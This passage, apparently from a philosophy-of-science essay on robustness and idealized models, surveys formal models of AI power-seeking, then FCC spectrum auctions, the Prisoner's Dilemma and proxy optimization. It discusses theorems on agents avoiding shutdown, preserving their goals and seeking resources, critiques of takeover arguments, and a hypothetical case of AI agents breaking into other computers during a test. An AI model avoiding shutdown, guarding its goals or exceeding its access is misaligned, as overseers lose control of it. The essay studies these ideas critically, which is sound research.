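The probability of 0.71 concerns where the models' result comes from. The philosopher Margherita Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's comparison with experiments fails here. The motion that Brown saw and the molecules that explain it are both part of the world. But even if real pesticides do increase the number of prey, that fact can't by itself explain why a set of equations implies that they do. Harris thinks the hypothesis would have to be that the result holds in the real system and that the models are adequate for detecting it, and not just by luck.

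Harris then argues that Schupbach's account fails when the models make incompatible assumptions about the target. Suppose two climate simulations represent clouds differently, and both imply that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2°C. Someone who thinks at most one representation of clouds can be adequate has to reject the hypothesis that both simulations are adequate. Someone who thinks the difference is irrelevant already expected them to agree. A third person may not know whether the difference matters, but she argues that this person is only unsure which of the two positions to take, and that the account fails for both.

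Her argument about the third person is doubtful. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the difference in how the simulations represent clouds is irrelevant to the result. If it is irrelevant, the simulations are certain to agree. If it matters, the chance that they agree is 0.5. When they do agree, the probability that the difference is irrelevant rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. The scientist has learned that the result is less likely to depend on how the simulation represents clouds. But this is only a fact about the simulations, and Harris is right that a conclusion about the climate needs something more.

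Harris suggests another reason why agreement might matter. If a detective knows that exactly one of ten people witnessed a murder and will tell the truth, and all ten name the same suspect, the detective can be sure of the culprit without explaining why the other nine agree. Similarly, the more models scientists try, the more likely it is that at least one is adequate. But scientists don't know that one of their models is adequate, so they would need some idea of how well the models cover the plausible ways of representing the target.

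To support a claim about the target, researchers also need evidence that the core mechanism operates there. Suppose the chance that it does is 0.4. In the invented example, the chance that the mechanism is present and produces the result, if nothing else interferes, is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, before the second model and about 0.29 after it. Further models could raise this chance to at most 0.4. Lehtinen similarly argues in a later paper that robustness strengthens a theorem's indirect links to evidence but doesn't make the theorem highly probable. To raise the chance above 0.4, researchers have to study the target itself, as ecologists can do by counting predators and prey before and after someone sprays a field.

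## Testing robustness on models of power-seeking

The shutdown argument is a good subject for robustness analysis because researchers have formalized instrumental convergence several times. Five of these models differ in their definition of power, the goals they include and how the agent chooses.

### Resources in a divided universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model Thorstad describes in detail, divide the universe into regions. At each of a fixed number of steps, the agent allocates resources among the regions and acts within each one. Resources spent in a region may yield more resources. The agent picks the strategy with the highest total utility across all regions and steps. Power in this model is a stock of resources.

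Their theorems concern "cheap lunches", ways of acting in a region that always return the resources invested and sometimes yield more. An agent that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The same holds for a region the agent cares about if it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

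Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe of bits, each of which is unspent, spent or disordered. The agent gains a unit of energy by disordering an unspent bit, and can use that unit to restore a spent bit in any region. It values unspent bits more in some regions than in others. Suppose an unspent bit is worth 1 per step in the region where people live and 3 per step in another region. Disordering a bit in the human region and restoring one in the other then gains 2 per step, so the agent disorders the human region's bits. If bits in the human region are worth 5 instead, the agent disorders bits in the other region to restore bits in the human one.

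The model contains no distribution over goals. It tells us what an agent will do given its weights, but not which weights to expect.

### Counting reshuffled rewards

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s and discount rate γ, the formula is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. R(s) is the reward for starting there, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. E is the average over the possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In the three-state model, Off then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. Desk has a power of 3/4, because the robot can settle in any of the three states and the best of three random rewards averages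 3/4.

This number depends on the distribution of rewards, and a distribution that favors Off would make Off the most powerful state. The main theorems therefore start from any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and cover every way of reshuffling which states get which rewards.

For example, suppose a robot stands in front of three doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to a closet, the right door leads to a studio and a library, and the third door turns the robot off. If the robot goes right, it can settle in either the studio or the library. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the closet, the studio, the library and the off state. The right door is best in 12 of them, and each of the other two doors is best in 6.

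The proof pairs these assignments by swapping the rewards of the closet and the studio. After the swap, each of the six assignments that favored the left door favors the right one. But only six of the twelve that favored the right door now favor the left, because the right door is still better when the library has the highest reward. So whichever four rewards we start with, the right door can't lose what Turner and colleagues describe as a vote among the reshuffled rewards.

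The vote counts every assignment equally, whichever ones designers are likely to choose.

The theorems have other conditions too. The version that holds at every discount rate requires an exact symmetry, in which one set of options contains a relabeled copy of another. The version for average reward applies more widely, but describes only where the agent tends to end up. It implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever in one particular spot, but not that it will avoid passing through that spot. The robot can't leave shutdown, however, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends not to enter shutdown at all. For the same reason, most reward functions make it best to stay alive in Pac-Man, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

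### Agents that do not choose optimally

Turner and Tadepalli's result needs only a decision procedure whose choices a change of settings can redirect.

A noisy version of the three-state robot shows why this can be enough. Suppose it goes to the state with the highest reward 60 percent of the time, the middle reward 30 percent and the lowest 10 percent. It is more likely to stay on than to shut down unless Off has the highest reward, so it favors staying on in four of the six reward orders, as the optimal robot does. A perverse robot that always goes to the state with the lowest reward also avoids Off in four of the six. But the result doesn't apply to a robot that shuts down whatever its rewards are, because changing its settings can't redirect it.

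This makes the model more relevant to trained systems, which rarely behave optimally. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a capable agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that seek power. As Thorstad points out, this conjecture goes well beyond what they proved.

### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. A desire function assigns a number to every way the world could be, including its entire history. Gallow assumes that no history has a higher expected value than another, that values above and below the average are equally likely, and that learning the value of one history reveals nothing about the value of another. Sia then maximizes expected utility.

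Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to be her favorite, and Gallow finds three such biases.

Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with uncertain consequences is an average over many histories, and averages tend to be moderate. An act with a certain outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad by her standards, so it is more likely to have the highest expected utility. If the values all come from the same bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for an even chance of two outcomes. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three available acts with probabilities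 of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

She is also biased toward keeping her desires. Suppose she can either choose between prizes *a* and *b* with her present desires, or first adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Even if she cares about whether her desires change, she is comparing the one history in which they change with the better of the two in which they don't. If the values of all three histories come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

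Finally, she is biased toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose that she can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, there is a 90 percent chance that she waits.

Gallow stresses that this is not a bias toward survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, if her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because most of the available plans begin with playing. Gallow also finds no general bias toward resources, technology or self-improvement.

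#### Whether random desires favor resources

A commenter on an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* argued that most random goals would favor early moves that give an agent more control later, such as improving technology. Gallow replied that such a move may be favored because it opens up more plans and disfavored because it leaves more to chance, and that it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The commenter answered that comparing complete plans is misleading, because most of the best plans might begin with the same move even if two particular plans are equally likely to be better. The commenter added that technology could be useful even without either of Gallow's two effects.

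A simple example suggests that both of them may be right, about different kinds of goals. Suppose a robot has ten moves to bring a marker as close as possible to a target on a line. An ordinary move shifts the marker by at most 1 centimeter. The robot can use its first move to install a better motor, after which each of the other nine can shift the marker by up to 10 centimeters. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 centimeters of the start, installing the motor gets the marker closer to it in 90 percent of cases.

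In Gallow's model, the motor would have no advantage if it added neither plans nor uncertainty. Sia's desires apply to whole histories, so moving the marker to a point with the motor and moving it there without the motor are unrelated outcomes. A marker one centimeter from a valued point is no better, on average, than one a meter away. Two other commenters objected to this assumption because we would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly.

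So the bias toward resources depends on whether goals treat similar outcomes alike. Most things people would call goals do, which supports the commenter's argument. But that is a claim about what agents want, and we can't infer it from knowing nothing about their desires.

### The range of things an agent can bring about

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses decision trees, in which an agent passes through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

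Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random but makes fewer assumptions than Gallow does. The distribution must not favor any outcome over another or rule out any utility function in advance, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. The utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

Suppose one position lets the agent have only tea, while another lets it choose tea, coffee or a lottery between them. If the agent prefers coffee, it will choose the second position. If it prefers tea, the positions are equally good and it picks one at random. When the two preferences are equally likely, it chooses the more powerful position 75 percent of the time. Tarsney proves that adding lotteries in this way always makes a position more likely to be chosen. If the new lotteries extend the range in every direction, as an all-purpose resource such as money might, the agent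 is practically certain to choose the larger range and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

Survival fits this definition well, because a destroyed agent has no choices left and a surviving agent can usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed by doing nothing. Tarsney acknowledges that this argument requires a little idealization, and that treating money or energy as useful for every possible end requires more.

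Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's range of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney shows that no definition of power can then rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will favor. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, because ruling that outcome out guarantees a result it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because a chance of 1/2 is better than 1/3. To predict which position is more popular, we would need to know how common each kind of agent is.

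Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost anything can satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney therefore says that the predictive value of his results depends on whether agents will have a real chance of gaining such power.

### What the five models agree on

Some of the assumptions vary from model to model, and others stay the same:

| Assumption | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Turner and colleagues | Turner and Tadepalli | Gallow | Tarsney |
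|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stands for power | Resources | Average ability to get reward | Access to more outcomes | Later choices, among other things | Range of achievable lotteries |
| Goals considered | Any weights on regions | All reshufflings of rewards | All reshufflings of settings | Independent random desires | Random utilities that favor no outcome |
| Agent always makes the best choice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
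| Value adds up over time | Yes | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Agent can change its own goal | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Goals reflect what designers want | No | No | No | No | No |
| People pursue goals of their own | No | No | No | No | No |

The last four models all show a tendency to keep options open. It persists when choices aren't optimal, when rewards don't add up over time, and when goals are distributed in several different ways. By Schupbach's criterion, these changes matter because each one ruled out a rival explanation of the result. This leaves a very simple explanation: the best item in a larger set is usually better than the best item in a smaller one, if nothing favors the items in the smaller set.

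The comparison gives less support to the result about preserving goals. Gallow derives it, but Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change, and the other models don't let the agent choose its goal. Gallow's derivation does use the same mechanism as the result about options, because an agent that keeps its desires can pick the best of several histories by its present standards. This makes the result more credible than a single unrelated model would, but unlike the result about options, it has not yet been shown to hold when the model is varied.

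The strength of the tendency is not robust, ranging in the examples from a few percentage points above chance to near certainty, depending on which acts are available and how the modeler counts them. Even in the three-state robot example, listing more ways of being off reduced the share of goals that favored staying on. Seeking resources is also less robust than keeping options open. Benson-Tilsen and Soares derive resource seeking for suitable weights, Turner and colleagues only conjecture it, Gallow finds no general bias toward it, and Tarsney supports it for resources that help with everything.

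None of the models shows that agents tend to take power away from people. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would do this. Tarsney points out that power, as he defines it, need not be scarce. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, and a model of that competition would have to include people.

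The remaining shared assumption may matter most. No model represents a designer trying to produce a particular goal, since four of them treat goals symmetrically and Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave them open. Adding more models without such a designer would tell us almost nothing about what happens when someone chooses the goals. Krakovna and Kramár's model goes a little further because training fixes some of the rewards, but it still assumes a distribution over the remaining possibilities. Another commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training produces.

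### From open options to catastrophe

Thorstad objects to using these theorems to argue that AI could permanently disempower humanity. That argument needs a strong premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue some means, such as power, to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Besides the wise fool problem, he raises four challenges.

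**Premise shifting.** The theorems establish something weaker than this premise. Money may help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent can value keeping its options open without being willing to disempower humanity to do so. Disempowering people might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

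A defender can reply that no single theorem has to establish the whole argument. If other evidence suggests that an agent wants something harmful, a theorem about avoiding shutdown helps explain why switching it off may be difficult. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power is also closer to the required premise, but it applies only to agents that have an opportunity to gain such power. The defender must still supply the other premises, since the claim that most goals favor keeping options open can't replace them.

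**Designer neutrality.** Thorstad distinguishes two readings of Turner and colleagues' claims about "most" rewards. If the claims are about what a particular agent will do, the reshuffled rewards are irrelevant, because the agent acts on the rewards it actually has or expects. If the claims are about which agent we might end up with, they depend on the assumption that a designer could easily have produced one of the reshuffled rewards instead, which the theorems don't support.

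The best reply is that designers may not be able to choose a system's goals precisely. As Tarsney describes the argument, if agents with most goals would seek power, and it is hard to be sure before deployment that training has removed this tendency, we shouldn't be extremely confident that a new agent lacks it. This is a reasonable way to use the theorems, but it depends heavily on the claim that training is difficult. Someone who accepts every proof but thinks designers can usually give a system roughly the goal they want has little reason to treat that goal as a random draw.

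**Threat durability.** A threat is less worrying if designers can easily remove it. Thorstad imagines replacing the single Off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the three-state robot can enter an eight-state Dreamland instead of turning off, the highest reward is in Dreamland in eight tenths of all orderings, so most reward functions favor going there.

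Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with a dilemma. If they accept the conclusion, they have found an easy way to make most agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, they can no longer count states without asking what the agent cares about. The second option is more plausible, and it preserves part of the argument. An agent that wants to cure a disease has a reason to stay out of Dreamland no matter how many sheep-counting states it contains, but that reason comes from the agent's goal, which counting states leaves out.

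Thorstad also suggests simpler safeguards. For example, an agent could estimate how likely people are to judge an act not to be catastrophic, and ignore any act that scores too low. Defenders can answer that a capable agent might find acts that fool the estimate, as Marklund and colleagues' model of a fixed proxy would suggest. They would then have to show that this is likely, and the power-seeking theorems don't help with that.

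**Amorality.** Suppose an agent can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If the true moral values of these acts were reshuffled among them, helping would usually no longer be the best act. This doesn't give us reason to expect a reasonably decent agent to harm her, because having many ways to act badly doesn't make any of them tempting. Thorstad argues that the theorems apply to agents with severe deficits in moral understanding or motivation, and that someone needs to show that advanced AI will have such deficits.

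Defenders can accept this and argue that training may produce systems that understand morality without being motivated by it. They can also point out, as Tarsney does, that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Both replies are fair, but neither provides the missing estimate of how often training produces such agents.

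Together, the objections show that the tendency to keep options open, which they don't refute, is only a small part of an argument for catastrophe, and that the other parts depend on facts about design and training.

### Connecting the result to trained systems

In comments on the online forum LessWrong, Turner later regretted the time he had spent on the power-seeking theorems and wrote that they made readers worse at thinking about realistic trained systems. He still endorsed the paper with Tadepalli because it doesn't require optimal choice. He has also argued that reward shapes a system during training but doesn't necessarily become what the system pursues. If he is right, a count of reward functions isn't a count of the goals that trained systems might have, even if every designer chose rewards at random.

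Researchers could train many copies of a system with different rewards, then give each copy a choice between two equally rewarding tasks, one of which leaves it with more options afterward. They could use the share of copies that chose that task to estimate how often the rewards people actually use lead systems to seek more options, without assuming that all goals are equally likely. They could then make the extra options useless for the task. A system that sought them only as a means should stop choosing them, but a system that had learned a general habit of gathering access might continue.

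A single incident would be relevant to only part of this. Suppose AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers, and investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The agents would then have sought access because it helped with something else, which fits the verbal argument about instrumental goals. But the access would have served a narrow purpose connected to the test, so the incident would be much weaker evidence that the agents would gather options they had no immediate use for, or try to keep power after the test. An experimenter could start to separate these possibilities by explaining the scoring to the agents in advance and checking, in a properly isolated copy of the test, whether they still tried to break in.

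## Models as open formulae

An experimenter can use the power-seeking theorems to decide what to measure without assuming that they hold for real systems. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks people often use models successfully in this way. In *Making Models Count*, she argues that idealized models contribute to successful explanations and policies by providing open formulae. An open formula is a template for a causal claim, and it becomes a claim only when someone fills in the blank.

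### A claim with a blank in it

*What Experimental Economics Teaches Us About Models* (Alexandrova 2008) uses a simple auction as an example. Two people bid for one item. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from, say, $0 to $100. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose your rival always bids half their value, so their bids are spread evenly from $0 to $50. If the item is worth $80 to you, a bid of $40 wins 80 percent of the time and gains you $40 when it does, or $32 on average. Bids of $30 and $50 both gain only $30 on average. Bidding half your value is the best reply whatever the item is worth to you, so when both people do it, neither has a reason to change.

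In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other person's bid, and both bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them. So in the model, the first-price rule causes people to bid less than that.

Alexandrova's template is roughly this: in a situation x, which may or may not meet the model's conditions C, feature F causes behavior B. Here, F is the first-price rule, B is bidding below one's value, and C includes perfectly rational bidders and evenly spread values. The x is a blank, as in "x is taller than Maria", which is neither true nor false until we say who x is.

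"Somebody is taller than Maria" has no blank, so it is already true or false. The corresponding claim about auctions is that in some situation that meets all of the model's conditions, F causes B. That claim is false if no bidders are perfectly rational. The open formula doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't imply that any such situation exists.

Alexandrova and Northcott describe three stages for getting from a model to an explanation:

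1. Pick a feature F and a behavior B from the model.
2. Fill in x to get a causal hypothesis, such as "Among students bidding for the first time, a first-price rule causes bids below value."
3. Confirm the hypothesis by finding or building a real setting in which F does cause B.

The conditions in stage 2 can come from anywhere, including past experiments and practical experience. They may even contradict the model, as the inexperienced students do. Following the philosopher Francesco Guala, Alexandrova argues that an experiment meeting every assumption of a model would teach us nothing, since we already know what follows from those assumptions.

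A model used as an open formula doesn't itself support a hypothesis about the world, so each hypothesis needs its own evidence. Successful de-idealization, or knowledge of a stable capacity, would let the model provide that support. Alexandrova and Northcott accept this limitation of open formulae because they think the other two methods are often unavailable, though they don't rule them out. If someone has good evidence that a real situation meets all of a model's assumptions, they can fill in x with those assumptions, and the derivation then supports the conclusion as it did in the birthday calculation.

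### Selling the airwaves

The main evidence for this account comes from the radio spectrum auctions of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC at first awarded licenses through hearings, and later by lottery. According to *The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, the lotteries attracted nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licenses, and it was only by chance that a license went to the company that valued it most. In 1993, Congress authorized auctions and gave the FCC about a year to start them.

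Other countries had already shown what could go wrong. New Zealand charged winners the second-highest bid and set no minimum price. A University of Otago student won a license for a small-town television station with a $5 bid and, as the only bidder, paid nothing. (Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions* calls the government's early sales tenders and dates its first auction to 1996.) The student's bargain wasn't typical, however. *New Zealand Spectrum Policy* (Crandall, 1998) found that the country's cellular licenses sold for about as much as comparable American ones, after adjusting for demographic differences.

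Australia sold satellite television licenses without asking for deposits. McAfee reports in *Auction Design for the Real World* that bidders withdrew their high bids, and the price of one license fell from A$212 million to A$117 million.

*Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994) lists questions that auction theory helped the FCC address, including whether bidding should be open or sealed. One concern was the winner's curse. Suppose a license is worth $100 million to any company that owns it, and three companies estimate its value at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The company with the highest estimate will probably win, and may pay too much. In an open auction, companies can see their rivals' bids and correct their estimates, so they have less reason to bid cautiously. But they can also collude more easily. The models did not show which effect was stronger. The FCC chose open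 bidding, which McMillan described as a judgment call.

Another question was whether to sell the licenses one at a time. McAfee and colleagues imagine a bidder who values two licenses at $1 each but at $3 together. If the bidder pays $2 for the first and then can't afford the second, it has lost $1. Selling everything at once lets bidders watch all the prices, but each would like to wait and see what the others do, and if they all wait, nobody bids. The theorists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson solved this with an activity rule. Under a 50 percent rule, for example, a company that hopes to win 12 licenses has to be active on at least six in every round.

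The models were still far from the real auction. They assumed that bidders were perfectly rational and had unlimited budgets, and nearly all of them covered the sale of a single item. The FCC was selling hundreds of licenses to companies that had never bid for spectrum before and probably had limited budgets. These differences can matter. *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions* (Bulow, Levin and Milgrom, 2009) lists budget problems among the things that make bidding in large auctions complex. Yet economists couldn't relax these assumptions and check the results, because nobody had a model that would let them.

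### What the laboratory tests found

Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, worked on the auctions from 1993 to 1994. Alexandrova and Northcott rely heavily on his account. In some of his experiments, the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until one was left. Bidders often stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they didn't want. They did this more when they could see that rivals were still bidding.

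An obvious remedy is to hide that information, but Plott found that whether this worked depended partly on details that no model described, such as the auction's software and furniture. If the bidders sat in the same room, the click of a key or the blink of a screen could reveal that somebody had dropped out.

The rules also affected one another. To use invented numbers, two rules might each raise revenue by $10 million when used alone but lower it by $5 million when used together. Someone who knew only their separate effects would expect a gain of $20 million. Plott therefore treated the rules, the software and the setting as a single package, and his team tested it again after every significant change.

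In the tests, Caltech students bid in mock auctions on the FCC's own software, using values the experimenters had assigned them. The experimenters then paid the same students to try to wreck the auction, for example by withdrawing and starting to bid again. A separate program repeated all the FCC program's calculations to check for errors. During the first real auction, Plott sat on a committee that advised the FCC on when to intervene, and he already knew from the experiments that changing the time between rounds would do little harm.

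The first auction opened on July 25, 1994. The Congressional Budget Office's *The FCC Auctions and the Future of Radio Spectrum Management* (1997) records that the first round drew bids of over $100 million. The seven auctions up to 1996 raised about $20 billion.

Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that this success confirmed the causal claim that this whole set of rules produced these results under these conditions. It did not confirm the auction models, since none of them implied the result. A design that works in one place may fail elsewhere. When Switzerland auctioned four licenses in 2000, the number of bidders fell from nine to four before the sale, and the government received one-fifteenth of what it had hoped for.

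### Who deserves the credit

McMillan advised the FCC, and McAfee worked for a company that planned to bid. Both gave game theory most of the credit. In McMillan's account, theorists knew what each rule tends to do and combined the rules so that their effects balanced. His account treats the models' results as stable findings about capacities. Alexandrova and Northcott reply that this account doesn't explain what justified the judgment calls. Plott, for instance, said that nobody knew what effect the winner's curse would have when licenses were worth more together than apart.

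The theorists have a better case than this reply suggests. The activity rule, which became a central part of the design, was a new solution to a problem they had found by reasoning about what bidders would want to do. Also, the FCC had already decided on open bidding and against bids for packages of licenses by the time of the later laboratory experiments. Those experiments could show that the chosen design worked, but not that it was better than designs they didn't test.

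Guala's history gives the experiments a larger role. He describes how researchers ran laboratory auctions that resembled the real one as closely as possible and compared how prices moved in each. In the laboratory they knew what each license was worth to each bidder, so they could tell that the final prices were efficient. The real prices followed a similar path, which suggested that they were efficient too. Guala thinks researchers have to establish this kind of similarity case by case.

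In *A tale of two auctions* (2008), the economist Edward Nik-Khah uses the FCC's archives to argue that commercial funding determined how far the economists took part and what they did, and that participants' accounts leave this out. Alexandrova and Northcott report his view that telephone companies exploited the ambiguity of the theory by presenting self-interested proposals as efficient ones. McAfee and colleagues, by contrast, say that academics were generally unwilling to defend their clients' goals against the public interest. They are describing their own conduct, so the archives deserve more weight on this point. Guala's earlier *Getting the FCC auctions straight* is a reply to a previous article by Nik-Khah.

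Researchers also dispute how well the auctions worked. Nik-Khah thinks large revenues were their only success. In *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, Fox and Bajari (2013) studied the sale of one block of licenses in 1995 and 1996 and estimated that four large regional licenses would have produced a more efficient result. These criticisms weaken the claim that careful testing had fully justified the design, though they don't restore the claim that the models predicted the outcome.

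### A template that rarely closes

The auction models at least led to hypotheses that people tested. Northcott and Alexandrova argue in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* that the Prisoner's Dilemma, social science's most famous template, has a much worse record, despite almost 16,000 articles about it since 1960.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, they each serve one year, and if both confess, they each serve five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so they both confess and serve five years, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent. But if the same two players face such a choice repeatedly, they can punish betrayal in the next round, and cooperation may be in their interest.

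The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain truces between enemy soldiers in the trenches of the First World War. He favored a strategy called Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Much of the history seems to fit. Soldiers retaliated when the other side broke a truce, and showed off their aim by shooting at empty barns. Truces collapsed when commanders began to order regular raids, which soldiers couldn't fake.

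Northcott and Alexandrova compared this explanation with the detailed history by John Ashworth that Axelrod had used. Soldiers typically retaliated three times over, whereas Tit-for-Tat retaliates once. They also broke truces often, which two sides playing Tit-for-Tat would never do. Truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and almost always between non-elite units. Ashworth explains this pattern, but the model does not. A critic writing for Good Authority denies that the soldiers were generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. If firing at the enemy mostly endangers the soldier who fires, for example, holding fire is the safer choice and there is no dilemma.

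The collapse after the raids is still evidence that reciprocity helped sustain the truces. One could fill in the template more narrowly, as "Between non-elite units that face each other for a long time, the prospect of retaliation causes restraint." But all the information in the blank would come from Ashworth, and the soldiers already understood reciprocity. Northcott and Alexandrova think the model even did some harm, by drawing attention away from how truces began and why most of the front had none.

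They admit that one case doesn't prove much. They chose it because it is the best-known detailed application of the model, and they found few others. In biology, a 2002 review accepted only one real example, a virus.

### What makes one template better than another

If a model only has to suggest hypotheses, the mathematics seems unnecessary. A rumor or a novel can suggest hypotheses too, and an executive who had once overpaid for a license could have recommended open bidding without a model. Kuorikoski et al., commenting on later work by Gilboa and colleagues, warn that too much freedom in interpreting a model can make evidence seem less necessary than it is.

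Alexandrova's account requires evidence for a hypothesis, in stage 3, but it makes it easy to praise a model. Northcott and Alexandrova share this concern, and say that it is all too easy to credit the Prisoner's Dilemma with inspiring insights that people already had.

Templates differ in how much they add to what people would have thought of anyway. The activity rule added something, unlike the advice that soldiers should retaliate. Templates also save work by helping designers decide which combinations of rules to try first. Ten optional rules allow 1,024 combinations, far too many to test in a laboratory.

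A good template, once filled in, also yields predictions that could turn out to be false. Northcott and Alexandrova complain that utility maximization fails this test because, as Shah also argued, it fits almost any behavior. The auction model is much more definite, since an experimenter can switch from a first-price to a second-price rule and measure the change in bids. The derivation also yields predictions that a story would not. With n bidders instead of two, and the other assumptions unchanged, each should bid (n − 1)/n of their value, which is two-thirds with three bidders and 90 percent with ten. If real bids don't rise as more people join, the experimenter knows that at least one of the derivation's assumptions doesn't apply and can check them one at a time.

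Even so, the only sure way to find out whether a template is useful is to try to close it. Alexandrova and Northcott compare auction designers to Formula One engineers, who all know much the same physics. The teams that spend the most on development and testing usually build the winning cars. Alexandrova and Northcott would judge new economic theory by how much it helps the people who build things, and they would rather see researchers apply the Prisoner's Dilemma to real cases in detail than develop further versions of it.

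## From template to tested hypothesis: optimizing a proxy

One claim about AI, that optimizing hard for an imperfect measure eventually makes things worse, has been through all three stages that Alexandrova and Northcott found in the spectrum auctions. Such a measure is called a proxy. For example, a news site might count clicks because it can't easily count well-informed readers. The claim resembles Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. But the adage could hold whether the thing people care about gets worse or merely stops improving.

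### A proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who can change the world only through a robot. The world has several attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. The person gives the robot a proxy that includes some attributes and omits at least one. The robot then raises the proxy's value as far as it can, and the person's preferences influence the robot only through the proxy.

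Suppose a news site has 10 units of effort to divide between attracting clicks (x) and checking facts (y). The true value to its readers is √x + √y, but the robot's proxy is x alone.

| Clicks, x | Fact-checking, y | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the robot does some good, because the site was neglecting clicks. After x = 5, each further unit harms readers more through lost accuracy than it helps them, though the proxy score keeps rising.

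Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about such cases. The first is that if the robot's changes settle to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This need not be bad, since the minimum might be comfortable.

The second theorem gives the conditions for harm. For a given level of true value, u, a state is acceptable if resources allow it and it is worth at least u. If the acceptable states lie within finite limits for every u, then whichever u we choose, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy leaves the person at u or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the acceptable states are unbounded for some u, a robot could fully optimize at least one incomplete proxy without leaving the person permanently below u.

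The proof of the harmful case starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score. The robot can still raise that score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and giving it to one in the proxy. So the highest scores lie outside the acceptable states, and a robot that gets close enough to the maximum must have left them, whatever optimization method it uses.

Both conditions matter in the example. If the true value were x + y, moving effort between them would not change the total, so the robot would do no harm. If an editor guaranteed at least 4 units of fact-checking, the robot would stop at x = 6, where the true value is 4.45, still better than at the start. Readers end up worse off than they began only if fact-checking can fall below 1 unit. The loss is limited here because √y can't go below zero. If the true value were √x + log y, the value would fall without limit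 as y approached zero.

The model also suggests two remedies. If the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. In the example, another unit of clicks is worth more than another unit of fact-checking until x reaches 5, so the person should stop the robot at that point. The proof that updating works assumes small steps and a robot that never wastes resources. If the robot might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

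### Filling in the blank

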